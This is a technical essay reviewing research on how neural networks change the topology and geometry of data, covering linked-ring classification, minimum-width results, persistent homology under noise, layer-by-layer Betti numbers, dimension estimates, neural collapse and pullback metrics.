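A residual network can fold using only ReLU. Each of its blocks adds its input back to its output through a skip connection, so the block computes x + G(x). If G(x) = 2 ReLU(−x), the block gives

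x + 2 ReLU(−x) = |x|.

The factor 2 matters because the block x + a ReLU(−x) folds the line only if a is greater than 1. For negative x, the block equals (1 − a)x, which increases with x if a < 1 and decreases if a > 1. If a = 1, the block is ReLU.

Attention, the operation with which transformers combine information from different tokens, can also fold. Ren and Lim give a coordinate x to two tokens that differ only in their position code. With the weights they choose, the output at the second token works out as

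x + 1 − sigmoid(25x + 3.5).

This function decreases as its input goes from about −0.27 to −0.01 and increases on either side of that interval, so near 0 its graph looks like a rounded V. After a suitable shift and rescaling, it can replace the absolute value.

Ren and Lim compare these architectures at equal width, but I think it is fairer to count a skip connection as extra width. On a bounded set of inputs, a plain layer of six ReLU neurons can replace a three-neuron residual block. Three of the neurons have large biases and pass the coordinates on, and the other three compute ReLU(−x). The attention construction likewise starts with two copies of every coordinate.

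Extra width alone can also separate the rings. Ren and Lim cite Hanin and Sellke's result that, for inputs with d coordinates, ReLU networks with d + 1 neurons per layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set as closely as we like. Four neurons per layer are therefore enough to give one ring an output near 0 and the other an output near 1, and the network doesn't have to unlink the rings in three dimensions to do this.

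### Flow-based models

Some architectures, such as neural ODEs, are more restricted than a plain ReLU network. A neural ODE replaces the stack of layers with a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x, t), and outputs the position x reaches after a fixed time. Since the equation has only one solution through each point at each time, two paths never meet, and running time backwards recovers the input. The map is therefore a homeomorphism, and every hidden representation has the same topology as the inputs.

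Flows can't even produce every homeomorphism. *Embedding Capabilities of Neural ODEs* (2023) gives the example of x ↦ −x on a line. The point 0 has to end where it started, and the path from 1 to −1 would have to cross the path of 0. Adding a second coordinate solves the problem because the plane can rotate by half a turn.

*Augmented Neural ODEs* (Dupont, 2019) adds coordinates for this reason. It reports that ordinary neural ODEs can often approximate functions they can't represent, but that the flows become complicated and require a lot of computation. *Equivariant Manifold Neural ODEs and Differential Invariants* (2024) cites a proof that doubling the number of coordinates is always enough for smooth invertible maps with smooth inverses.

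Ren and Lim rank the architectures by what they can do to shapes without extra width. Flow-based models can only deform them. Plain networks with monotonic activations can also merge separate pieces and fill holes, but they can't unlink two classes. Neither can autoencoders built from such layers if their bottleneck has the same width d. Residual networks, attention and networks with GELU or similar activations can do all of this, including unlinking classes.

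### What training finds

Ren and Lim tested the theorem on 6,000 points from two slightly thickened rings, holding back a fifth of them for evaluation. All networks had three neurons per layer, and each combination of activation and depth had 30 runs with different random seeds. These are some of the accuracies on the held-out points, in per cent:

| Layers | ReLU, mean | ReLU, best | GELU, mean | GELU, best |
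|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.3 | 92.8 | 89.3 | 92.9 |
| 5 | 77.1 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| 8 | 63.1 | 92.6 | 91.1 | 100.0 |
| 12 | 57.7 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 100.0 |
| 16 | 53.5 | 91.4 | 72.8 | 92.6 |
| 20 | 50.3 | 54.4 | 52.8 | 90.1 |

No ReLU run at any depth exceeded 92.8% accuracy, while the best GELU runs classified every held-out point correctly at depths from 5 to 12. But the mean accuracy for GELU was only about 90%, so training did not always find a useful fold even though the networks could fold.

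Residual networks were more reliable. Ren and Lim report a best run of 100% and a mean between 96.6% and 98.5% at every depth from 3 to 8. The comparison is not exact, because each residual block contains two layers and they used a slightly different optimiser for these networks.

At 20 layers, the ReLU networks did no better than chance on average. Accuracy fell with depth because training failed, not because deeper networks can represent less. On bounded data, a ReLU layer with large enough biases can pass its input on unchanged, so a 20-layer network can compute anything that a 3-layer network can.

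Ren and Lim measured the smallest distance between the two classes at each layer. In a ReLU network it dropped from 0.83 at the input to 0.06 after the first layer and 0.00 after the second, so the rings had touched. In a GELU network it dropped to 0.11, by which point the linking number was already 0, and then grew to 1.41 by the last layer. They also trained a residual network of width 2 on the disc and ring, and its first block learned something close to 2 ReLU(−x).

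### How nearly perfect a narrow network can be

Ren and Lim call the level of about 90% a topological ceiling. This is misleading, since their theorem only rules out 100%. Kim, Min and Park (2023), in *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain*, proved that much better results are possible. They distinguish two kinds of approximation. Uniform approximation requires the error to be small at every input, while L^p approximation only requires the average of its p-th power to be small. For functions on a cube with d_x input and d_y output coordinates, the width that ReLU networks need for L^p approximation is exactly

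max(d_x, d_y, 2).

For two thickened rings and one output, this is 3, so a deep enough ReLU network with three neurons per layer can misclassify as small a fraction of their volume as we like. One way to picture this is to cut a tiny gap in one ring so that the other can slip out, which misclassifies only the points in the gap. Olah suspected in 2014 that a network could reach very high accuracy despite a small snag of this kind.

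Uniform approximation needs a width of at least d_x + 1, which is four for the rings. Proofs of this bound predate the use of linking numbers to derive it. One is in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (2018), which found topological limits that hold at any depth. More outputs can require more width. Yang and colleagues cite a general upper bound of d_x + d_y + 1 on the width needed with continuous, nonpolynomial activations.

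The gap between the two kinds of approximation explains why linking can be hard to detect from accuracy figures. For two linked spheres in five dimensions, Ren and Lim report a best accuracy of 98.6% for plain ReLU networks with five neurons per layer, higher than the 97.0% for Swish, which can fold. Their explanation is that the region where the classes entangle takes up a smaller share of the volume in higher dimensions.

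A harder version of the task had up to 50 linked pairs in the same space. With 10 or more pairs, the best network with GELU or Swish beat the best network with ReLU by about 4 percentage points. Skip connections did not help consistently, although they should have helped too. With 10 pairs, the best residual network reached 85.4% accuracy and the best plain ReLU network 87.9%. With 50 pairs, no architecture got above 85%, so most of the errors must have come from something other than an inability to fold.

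### Linked classes in photographs

Ren and Lim also looked for links in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, but linking numbers of loops are defined only in three dimensions. So they used principal component analysis (PCA) to project all the pictures onto the three directions in which the pictures vary most. Within each class they joined nearby points into a network, then computed linking numbers between loops from different classes.

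They repeated this 11 times with randomly altered copies of the pictures. Of the 45 pairs of classes, 27 were linked in more than 70% of the runs. Deer and dogs were linked in 91% of the runs, and frogs and ships in 18%. The more consistently two classes were linked, the more often classifiers confused them, with a correlation of about 0.48. The average distance between two classes had a somewhat weaker correlation with confusion, 0.41.

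Activations that can fold also had a small advantage on a linked pair of classes. In eight-layer image networks without skip connections, the best of them reached 90.8% on deer against dogs, compared with 89.6% for the best monotonic activation. For frogs against ships, the difference was 0.1 points. The advantage disappeared with skip connections.

On the task of distinguishing birds from deer, GELU's advantage over ReLU was largest near a pair of linked loops, at 6.5 percentage points. But only 31 test pictures were that close to the loops, so the difference is about two pictures.

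Ren and Lim stress that this evidence is correlational and that it depends on the projection to three dimensions. Deer and dogs look alike, which could explain both the links and the confusion. I think the projection is the bigger problem, because two loops that are far apart in 3,072 dimensions can easily look linked in three. When they replaced PCA with random projections, they found links in 31 to 43 of the 45 pairs, compared with 21 for PCA in the same test.

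### What this means for wide networks

The theorem applies to the original pictures only if the dimensions of the two classes add up to 3,071, because linking requires m + n + 1 = d. If they add up to less, there is always room to move one class away from the other without contact. For example, two classes of dimension 30 can link in 61 dimensions but not in 3,072. Real image classes could still contain linked pieces of high enough dimension, but nobody has shown that they do.

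Most networks also have layers wider than the dimension of the manifold on which their inputs lie, and often wider than the input itself. Ren and Lim point out that wide networks can still contain narrow parts, such as the reduced channels in a bottleneck block or the projections inside an attention head. For these parts, they recommend GELU, skip connections or a little extra width before the narrowing. This seems sensible, though a bottleneck is a topological obstacle only if the classes are still linked when they reach it, and an earlier wide layer may already have unlinked them.

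Even where the theorem applies, its threshold predicts little about training. Ren and Lim placed ten linked pairs of three-dimensional spheres in seven dimensions and varied the width of plain five-layer ReLU networks. Perfect separation is impossible at width 7 and possible at width 8, but mean accuracy was 87.9% at width 7 and 86.7% at width 8. It then rose gradually, to 95.4% at width 14 and 99.6% at width 35. Most of the improvement came at widths well above the threshold, presumably because wider networks are easier to train.

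Olah has become more sceptical of the approach in general. In an online discussion of the essay *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), Olah wrote that topology had been useful in places but had brought only limited progress after a decade of work. Olah added that treating concepts as directions in activation space had worked much better.

Extra width affects hidden representations mainly by letting a network separate its classes without changing their topology. With three neurons per layer, the construction that separated the Hopf link folded both rings into arcs. A wider layer can keep the three original coordinates and add a fourth that is near 0 on one ring and near 1 on the other. A hyperplane then separates the rings, and each is still a circle.

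## What measurements of trained networks show

A wide layer lets a network separate its classes without changing their topology, but training need not find that solution. To measure topology in trained networks, researchers pass many inputs through them, collect the activation vectors at each layer and estimate Betti numbers from these points. The estimates depend on the distance measure and the scale, and two choices of these have led to very different accounts of the same kind of network.

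### Persistent homology, step by step

A finite set of points has no loops, so we have to join the points before we can look for any. Persistent homology joins points that lie within a given distance of each other, and records which loops appear and disappear as that distance grows. Suppose the sample is 12 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1.

1. Choose a distance. Here we use the ordinary straight-line distance.
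2. Choose a scale r and join every two points that are at most r apart. Fill in each triangle whose corners are all joined, each tetrahedron whose corners are all joined, and so on. The result is the Vietoris–Rips complex, and linear algebra gives its Betti numbers.
3. Increase r from 0, and note the scale at which each hole appears (its birth) and the scale at which it fills in (its death). Below r = 0.52 the 12 points are separate pieces. At 0.52 each point joins its two neighbours, which leaves one piece with one loop. At r = √3 ≈ 1.73, triangles with corners a third of the way around the circle fill in the middle, and the loop dies.
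4. Choose a cut-off. The persistence of this loop, its death minus its birth, is 1.21. Irregular samples also produce small loops that die soon after birth, and the researcher has to decide which loops are persistent enough to count.

Naitzat and colleagues quote a theorem about when this kind of procedure must succeed. If every point of M has a sample point within r/2, and r is less than about 0.77 times the reach of M, then the union of the balls of radius r around the sample points has the same homology as M. For the unit circle, whose reach is 1, nine evenly spaced points are enough.

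### A loop that noise can hide

Squashing the circle gives the ellipse (cos θ, ε sin θ), which has half-width ε. The ellipse is still topologically a circle for every ε above 0, so its exact β1 is 1. It loses its loop only at ε = 0, where it folds onto an interval.

Measuring that loop gets harder long before ε reaches 0. The reach of the ellipse is ε², so at ε = 0.1 the theorem requires about 525 evenly spaced points instead of nine, although in practice about 40 would show a loop between scales 0.1 and 0.2. Noise is a worse problem because more data does not remove it. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. Near the middle of the ellipse, the points then form two bands centred at heights ε and −ε. If σ is at least ε, the combined density of the bands has a single peak, so even an unlimited sample looks like a filled strip.

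The effective topology of a hidden representation is the topology visible at a stated noise level or distance scale. The ellipse has the effective topology of a circle when the noise is well below ε and of an interval when the noise is well above ε, but its exact topology is the same in both cases. The nearly flat torus that Brandon and colleagues' trained network learned is another example.

Which of the two matters depends on the use. In a noiseless network, a later layer can recover the round circle by multiplying the second coordinate by 1/ε. If noise enters before that multiplication, the layer magnifies the noise along with the loop.

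### Noise in many dimensions

A hidden layer may have thousands of coordinates, and a little noise in each can add up. In *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) sampled 1,000 points from a circle of radius 1, placed them in 50 dimensions and added Gaussian noise to every coordinate. They scored detection of the circle as (p1 − p2)/p1, where p1 and p2 are the persistences of the most and second most persistent loops. The score is close to 1 when one loop clearly stands out. With straight-line distance, it reached 0 at σ ≈ 0.2, a noise level that only thickens the ring in two dimensions.

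The failure occurs because noise in d dimensions adds 2dσ² on average to the squared distance between two points. With d = 50 and σ = 0.2 this is 4, the square of the circle's diameter. Points that should be neighbours are then about 2 apart, and opposite points are about 2.8 apart. The loop can only appear at around r = 2 and fills in at around √7 ≈ 2.6, so it is hard to distinguish from the small accidental loops. Damrich and colleagues also fixed σ at 0.25 and raised the dimension, losing the circle at about 30 dimensions, where 2dσ² is 3.75. By the same rule, noise with σ ≈ 0.022 would hide a unit circle in a layer of 4,096 neurons.

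Most networks add no random noise after training, but variation in the inputs beyond what a researcher is studying has a similar effect. For example, if a researcher is looking for the circle formed by an object's angles in photographs, changes in the background also move the activation vectors.

A common remedy is to join each point to its k nearest neighbours and measure distance by counting steps along the resulting graph. This helped only modestly with the noisy circle, because a single edge across the middle creates a shortcut and the loop fills in too early. Damrich and colleagues had more success with distances that account for all routes through the graph. One of these, effective resistance, treats every edge as an electrical resistor, so one stray edge makes little difference. With effective resistance, they reliably detected the circle in 50 dimensions. On a torus sampled with 1,000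 points, it did no better than straight-line distance, but a denser sample restored its advantage.

They also tested these methods on six sets of gene-activity data from single cells, for which biology predicts the number of loops. Some of the most persistent loops ran through implausible sets of cells. A high score therefore does not show that a method found the expected loop, so the points that form the loop are worth checking.

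Estimates from a neural network can fail in a similar way. Shahidullah (2022), in *Topological Data Analysis of Neural Network Layer Representations*, trained a network with hidden layers of 10, 30 and 10 neurons to recognise points on a closed surface in four dimensions. The paper calls the surface a torus with a Klein bottle-like twist, but its formula describes a Klein bottle, which has the two loops reported when homology is computed modulo 2. The first two layers showed topological features like those of the inputs, though less persistent. With ReLU, the third layer's data were too noisy to analyse. The features seemed to last longer with tanh, but the third layer was also unrecognisable.

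Shahidullah calls the results inconclusive. For the tanh version, the problem may well be the measurement, because five random tanh neurons per layer are enough to preserve a surface's topology, and every hidden layer had at least ten.

### Betti numbers from layer to layer

The founding experiment on trained networks is the one by Naitzat and colleagues. They avoided the problem of unknown input topology by constructing three datasets, each with two entangled classes, and tracked one class from layer to layer:

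| Tracked class | Other class | Betti numbers of the tracked class |
|---|---|---|
| Nine discs | A large disc with nine holes, which the discs fill | (9, 0, 0) |
| Nine solid rings | Nine solid rings, each linked with one of the first nine | (9, 9, 0) |
| Nine spherical shells | A ball inside each shell and a larger shell around it | (9, 0, 9) |

The experiments used at least 30 trained networks for each combination of dataset, activation function, depth and width. Most networks had 15, 25 or 50 neurons per hidden layer, and depths ranged from four to ten layers. Every network in the analysis classified all its training points correctly and misclassified about 0.01% of new points.

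To measure topology, they defined the distance between two points as the number of steps between them on a nearest-neighbour graph. This distance stays the same when a layer enlarges or shrinks the whole representation. They chose the number of neighbours (14 for the discs and 35 for the other two datasets) and a cut-off of 2.5 steps to give the correct Betti numbers for the inputs. Keeping these settings for every layer saved a lot of computation, because they had to search over scales only once for each dataset.

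The tracked class nearly always had Betti numbers (1, 0, 0) by the output, those of a single piece without holes. These numbers fell fastest in ReLU networks, more slowly in leaky ReLU networks, and slowest in tanh networks. The loops of the linked rings lasted longest, especially with tanh. Most of the change in shallow networks came in the last layers. Naitzat and colleagues concluded that networks work by simplifying topology, and that ReLU outperforms tanh because ReLU is not a homeomorphism and so can simplify topology faster.

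For handwritten digits, they reduced each picture to 50 coordinates, trained networks to tell zeros from other digits, and calculated Betti numbers for the zeros. The table gives the sum β0 + β1 + β2 at three scales.

| Scale | Activation | Input | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | ReLU | 525 | 106 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | tanh | 525 | 356 | 233 | 156 | 30 | 9 |
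| 2.5 | ReLU | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | tanh | 6 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| 3.5 | ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.5 | tanh | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Before they enter the network, the same pictures have a total Betti number of 525, 6 or 1, depending on the scale. At the largest scale the total is already 1, so the network can't simplify the topology any further.

In the tanh rows, all nine hidden layers have ten neurons, so if the weight matrices have full rank, each layer after the first is a homeomorphism onto its image and the exact topology must be the same in all nine. But at scale 2.5, the measured total is 5 in the first hidden layer, 1 in the third, 14 in the fifth and 1 in the eighth. These can only be changes in effective topology. On the synthetic data, the number of connected pieces sometimes rose from one tanh layer to the next, which is also impossible for the exact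 images of a continuous network.

Naitzat and colleagues recognise that tanh preserves topology in exact arithmetic, and they attribute the changes to rounding. A computer rounds tanh(x) to 1 once x exceeds about 19 in double precision, or about 3.5 in the 16-bit format they discuss, so points that push a neuron beyond that value can merge. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require such large values, is that the layers move parts of the representation closer together and further apart relative to the fixed scale.

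The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) describes a measure by Wheeler and colleagues that, instead of using a single scale, combines the persistence of holes at all scales into one number for each layer. This avoids having to choose a scale, but the number still changes when a layer squashes a loop without closing it.

### Points that are close and points that coincide

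Beshkov repeated the experiment with 30 ReLU networks for each synthetic dataset, each with nine layers of 15 neurons. Betti numbers computed with the nearest-neighbour method again fell quickly in the early layers. Those computed with quotient homology, which treats two inputs as one only if their activation vectors are equal, fell much more slowly on all three datasets. Regions of low rank were rare, so the difference is unlikely to come from collapse that quotient homology ignores. Beshkov concludes that the early layers only twist the data until it looks as if holes have disappeared.

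The squashed circle shows how both measurements can be correct. Suppose n evenly spaced angles are placed on (cos θ, ε sin θ) and each point is joined to its k nearest neighbours. Near the middle, a point's k nearest neighbours on its own side lie within about πk/n of it, and the opposite side is 2ε away. The graph therefore joins the two sides once ε is below about πk/(2n). This threshold is nearly the same all along the ellipse, because the gap and the spacing shrink together towards the ends. For k = 14, the loop disappears from the graph at ε ≈ 0.22 with 100 points and at ε ≈ 0.022 with 1,000. The network has not glued any points together in either case, so quotient homology would still give one loop.

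Naitzat and colleagues thus measured how soon separate discs become neighbours, which matters to anything that reads the hidden layer with limited precision. Beshkov measured how soon the discs touch, which is what the theorems about homeomorphisms describe.

Beshkov's algorithm can miss gluings, as we saw earlier, which could make the fall look slower than it is, especially since Beshkov used fewer points than the original study for two of the datasets. But there is good reason to expect late gluing in networks of this width. The inputs have at most three dimensions, so the image of each affine region does too. Two such images in a 15-dimensional layer usually don't intersect, just as two lines in a room usually don't, unless most of the neurons are inactive on both regions.

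Another of Beshkov's experiments fits this explanation. The inputs were four concentric spheres with radii 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The first and third were in one class, and the second and fourth were in the other. Beshkov trained ten networks on each of three versions, which used circles, ordinary spheres and three-dimensional spheres. The hidden layers had 25 neurons and the output had two. In the network that Beshkov plots layer by layer, overlaps appear only in the last layer.

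The overlaps appear in the same place before and after training, so the network cannot have learned their position. It probably follows from the layer widths, because pieces with two or more dimensions have plenty of room to stay separate in 25 dimensions but very little in two. Training made the overlaps smaller in volume and more numerous, although the increase in number was statistically significant only for the two- and three-dimensional spheres.

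### Can a layer raise the dimension?

Researchers also estimate the dimension of hidden representations, and some of the results look impossible. Gafvert, Grindrod and colleagues (2024), in *On the hidden layer-to-layer topology of the representations of reality*, passed 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs through a residual network with 104 layers. They estimated the dimension at eight stages:

| Stage | Coordinates | Estimated dimension |
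|---|---|---|
| Input | 3,072 | 32.4 |
| First ReLU | 16,384 | 51.2 |
| End of first stack of layers | 65,536 | 93.5 |
| End of second stack | 32,768 | 67.0 |
| End of third stack | 16,384 | 44.9 |
| Global average pooling | 256 | 16.2 |
| Final linear layer | 10 | 8.1 |
| Softmax (conversion to probabilities) | 10 | 2.8 |

The estimates varied much less across random subsets of the photographs than between layers. The proposed explanation for the rise is "pleating", in which the network repeatedly folds the manifold until it fills extra dimensions, like a space-filling curve.

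But network layers are Lipschitz, so they cannot raise the dimension of their inputs. A ReLU network makes only finitely many folds, too few to produce a space-filling curve. If the inputs really had dimension 32, no layer could have dimension 93.

The estimates come from an algorithm called TwoNN, which divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. If the points are independent and their density is constant nearby, this ratio exceeds x with probability x⁻ᵐ on an m-dimensional manifold. The median ratio is therefore 2^(1/m), which is 2 for a curve and about 1.41 for a surface. As m rises from 32.4 to 93.5, the median ratio falls from 1.022 to 1.007. The second neighbour is then typically 0.7% further away than the first, instead of 2.2%.

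Several things besides dimension can change this ratio. *IdEst* (2026) gives the example of points spaced evenly along a helix. Each point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away, so the ratio is close to 1. As the number of points increases, TwoNN's estimate of the dimension grows towards infinity, even though the curve is one-dimensional.

Stretching can also raise the estimated dimension. Suppose we scatter 100 points at random over a ribbon of length 1 and width 0.001. The points are typically about 0.01 apart along the ribbon, so its width hardly affects which points are neighbours, and TwoNN gives a dimension near 1. If a layer then multiplies the width by 1,000, the ribbon becomes a square and the estimate rises to about 2, even though the map is linear and invertible and folds nothing. The early layers of an image network could raise the estimate in this way by amplifying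 fine detail that contributes little to the distance between raw pictures.

Folds closer together than the sample points would also raise the estimated dimension, so pleating could still be part of the explanation. Gafvert and colleagues offer some further evidence for pleating. They found that the sum of log(death/birth) over all loops fell in the early layers as the estimated dimension rose. But spreading the points over more directions makes the distances between them more alike, as in the noisy circle, and that would reduce the sum with or without folds.

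More photographs would not easily settle the matter, because halving the distance between neighbours on a 32-dimensional manifold takes about 2³², or four billion, times as many points. The estimates therefore describe the data at a coarse scale, and "effective dimensions" would be a more accurate name for them. Schulte and Rügamer similarly argue from theory and experiment that the common estimators do not track the true dimension of hidden representations. The fall in dimension at the end of the network is easier to explain, since ten outputs cannot have more than ten dimensions.

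### Networks that also have to reconstruct

Training a network only to classify does little to keep apart two groups of inputs with the same label. In a predictive coding network, each layer must also predict the activity in the layer below, and the activities settle over many steps to reduce the prediction errors. Fixing the output and letting the network settle gives a reconstructed input.

Shaw, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks*, trained 30 predictive coding networks of each architecture on the nine discs from Naitzat and colleagues' experiment. Every network had eight hidden layers and reached at least 99.9% accuracy. For each network, they calculated the average layer at which the number of connected pieces falls. This was on average 3.6 layers later than in ordinary feedforward networks with the same widths, activation function and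 accuracy, and it was later for every architecture they tested.

Among the predictive coding networks, larger ones merged the discs later, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.79 depending on the activation function. Networks that merged them later also reconstructed inputs better (a correlation of −0.58 with reconstruction error). Shaw and colleagues suggest that early merging destroys information needed for reconstruction. But larger networks might reconstruct better for other reasons, which would explain at least part of the correlation. Their reconstruction test also starts from a class label and checks whether the result lies near some training input of that class, so it does not test whether the network can recover a particular input from a hidden layer.

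Shaw and colleagues used the same kind of nearest-neighbour graph as Naitzat and colleagues, with 14 neighbours and a cut-off of 2.5, so "merging" again means coming close together. They also count any fall in the number of pieces as permanent, even if the number rises again. In one ReLU network whose layers alternate between 30 and 15 neurons, the number fell steadily and did not recover in the wider layers. They interpret this as genuine simplification. The result is evidence against one artefact, temporary squeezing in the narrow layers, but discs that move close together and stay there would produce the same curve.

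For handwritten digits, the paper reports a similar decline in the number of pieces but omits the reconstructions because they were unstable or of low quality. The evidence linking topology to reconstruction therefore comes only from the nine discs.

### Does a classifier need simpler topology?

A network can separate its classes without simplifying their topology, though Naitzat and colleagues' results might suggest otherwise. For example, the three tanh units that separated a disc from the ring around it kept the topology of both. Beshkov points out that a linear classifier only needs the two classes to lie on opposite sides of its boundary, whatever their topology. Naitzat and colleagues illustrate two ways to separate a pair of concentric circles, one that folds the plane and one that goes through three dimensions.

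Some simplification at the output is unavoidable, because a single number between 0 and 1 cannot represent a loop, but this does not explain why classes also become simpler in the hidden layers. A likely reason is that the usual loss function keeps decreasing as correctly classified examples move farther from the boundary. For two classes, the cross-entropy loss of an example is ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z measures how far the example lies on the correct side of the boundary. An example at z = 1 is already classified correctly and has a loss of 0.31, but moving it to z = 5 reduces the loss to 0.007. Training therefore continues to move examples after it has eliminated all errors.

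Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied where this leads. They trained 480 image classifiers, covering three kinds of architecture and seven datasets, and continued long after the training error had effectively reached zero. They found four tendencies in the last hidden layer:

- The activation vectors of each class converge on their average.
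- The class averages, measured from the overall average, approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle approaches −1/(C − 1), so ten classes end up about 96 degrees apart.
- The weight vectors of the final classifier line up with the class averages.
- The classifier's decision approaches a simple rule: choose the class with the nearest average.

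They call this neural collapse. Despite the name, it describes whole classes and can involve either of the two ways in which ReLU networks glue inputs together. In the limit, each class is a single point, so any loop within a class is gone. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) describes the arrangement as provably optimal for standard supervised objectives. We can see why if we fix the length of the activation vectors. A single direction then minimizes the loss for every example in a class, so any spread within the class raises the loss. Beshkov cites neural collapse as a simplification that happens even though the classifier doesn't need it.

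However, a network does not reach the limit in finitely many steps. If training shrinks a class from a circle of radius 1 to one of radius 0.001, the variation within the class is nearly gone but the loop is intact. A nearest-neighbour graph of the class would be unchanged, because shrinking everything equally does not change which points are neighbours. But at a fixed straight-line distance scale of 0.1, the class would look like a single point.

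Papyan and colleagues also measured variation only among training images. These are finitely many points, so their convergence does not show what happens to the manifold between them.

Neural collapse also depends on the task. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists conditions under which researchers expect it, including noise-free labels and training beyond zero error. Next-word prediction does not have noise-free labels, because identical passages can continue in different ways.

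## What an inherited topology leaves to geometry

Training can shrink a class of inputs to a thousandth of its original size without removing its loop. The topology then stays the same, and only the geometry changes. Pellegrino and Chadwick's Proposition S7.1 gives conditions under which a hidden layer inherits the topology of its inputs. Random weights meet the rank condition, so an untrained network already has the inherited topology, and a trained network keeps it unless training has lowered the rank of a weight matrix. Pellegrino and Chadwick conclude that the topology "does not reflect the computations learned by the network" and recommend studying geometry instead, because it varies continuously with the weights.

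We can't learn which weights training found from an observation that is the same for every set of full-rank weights. But the topology can still matter to the computation. A network that has to output (cos θ, sin θ) needs a loop in every hidden layer, even if its random starting weights already provided one.

### The pullback metric

Pellegrino and Chadwick describe geometry with the pullback metric, which measures how far the hidden representation moves for a small step on the input manifold. Suppose M has coordinates θ1, …, θm and the layer has n neurons with activations z1, …, zn. Let J be the n × m matrix of the derivatives ∂z_k/∂θ_i. The pullback metric is the m × m matrix

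G = JᵀJ.

A small step δ on M moves the activation vector by approximately Jδ, and the squared length of that movement is (Jδ)ᵀ(Jδ) = δᵀGδ. The diagonal entries of G therefore measure how sensitive the layer is to each coordinate. An off-diagonal entry is zero if changes in the two coordinates move the activation vector in perpendicular directions.

On a circle there is only one coordinate, and G is the single number |dz/dθ|². Its square root is the speed at which the activation vector moves as θ increases. Take a layer with two tanh neurons,

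z = (tanh(a cos θ), tanh(b sin θ)).

Differentiating both coordinates and adding the squares gives

G = a² sin²θ (1 − tanh²(a cos θ))² + b² cos²θ (1 − tanh²(b sin θ))².

Suppose the weights start at a = b = 0.5, and that training the network to tell the upper half of the circle from the lower half raises b to 3. The speed √G in the first quarter of the circle is then as follows (the other quarters mirror it):

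| Angle | Speed with b = 0.5 | Speed with b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (class boundary) | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 30° | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 45° | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 60° | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 90° (class centre) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Increasing b from 0.5 to 3 makes the layer six times as sensitive at the boundary. The parts of the circle within 20 degrees of a boundary then make up 57% of the loop's length, up from 23%. The hidden representation remains a loop for all nonzero values of a and b.

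According to Pellegrino and Chadwick, the metric G carries all the information about the intrinsic geometry of the hidden representation. This is true only if the network is injective on M. The maps (2 cos θ, 2 sin θ) and (cos 2θ, sin 2θ) both have G = 4 at every angle, but the first traces a circle of radius 2 once, and the second traces a circle of radius 1 twice. Because G describes one small neighbourhood at a time, it can reveal collapse, where some speed drops to zero, but not an overlap between distant parts of M.

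Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, mention that collapse can be handled by treating all points at distance zero under G as one point, which gives a quotient with an ordinary metric. This doesn't help with overlap. On the doubled circle, a point and its opposite have the same activation vector, but the path between them has positive length under G, so the quotient keeps them separate.

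### Stretching at class boundaries

Pellegrino and Chadwick computed this metric for their half-circle classifier with three hidden neurons. They trained it for 1,000 steps on the squared error at 200 evenly spaced angles, with targets of +1 and −1 for the two halves. In the trained network, the hidden layer stretched the circle around the two class boundaries, so a small change of angle there moved the activation vector a long way. The untrained network showed no such stretching. When they repeated the experiment with other activation functions, the results were consistent after training, although the metric had differed between functions beforehand.

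The theory that Zavatone-Veth and colleagues developed suggests why an untrained layer treats the boundaries like any other part of the circle. For an infinitely wide layer with random Gaussian weights, they derive a metric on the input space of the form

G = c (I + k x xᵀ),

where x is the input and the numbers c and k depend only on its distance from the origin. A step along a circle around the origin is perpendicular to x, so the second term contributes nothing and the layer stretches every part of the circle equally. A layer of three neurons will deviate from this, but it has no reason to favour the class boundaries.

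Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found that training breaks this symmetry in larger networks too. They measured √(det G), the factor by which a layer magnifies small areas. It grew along the class boundaries in shallow networks trained on two-dimensional problems, and deep residual networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. They also found magnified areas in networks trained without labels. In 1999, Amari and Wu had already proposed adjusting a support vector machine, an earlier kind of classifier, so that it enlarged the area near its boundary and separated the classes better.

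However, a network could learn the task well without any stretching in its hidden layer, even with a perfectly even metric there. In the two-neuron example, the starting weights of 0.5 already allow a sharp decision if the output unit computes tanh(20 z2), which reaches 0.94 only 10 degrees past the boundary. With b = 3, an output weight of 3.6 gives the same sharpness. Only the final output has to change quickly at the boundary, so training can sharpen the decision in the hidden layer, in the output weights or in both.

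Factors other than the task can also cause stretching. Pellegrino and Chadwick point out that slightly deforming the input circle would generally change the hidden representation's geometry, even if the target for every angle stayed the same. If one class were more frequent during training, the network would stretch the two sides of each boundary unequally. So it is important to compare the trained metric with an untrained one and with the spacing of the inputs, as Pellegrino and Chadwick did.

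They also tested whether changes in the metric matter to a network's performance, using a recurrent network of 100 neurons. The network received two noisy inputs and a context signal that indicated which of them was relevant, and it had to output the sign of the relevant one. The results were:

| Training | Mean squared test error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.001 ± 0.002 |
| With a penalty for unequal sensitivity to the two inputs | 0.239 ± 0.257 |
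| Recurrent weights left untrained | 0.234 ± 0.259 |
| Recurrent weights trained only to favour the relevant input, then frozen | 0.001 ± 0.001 |

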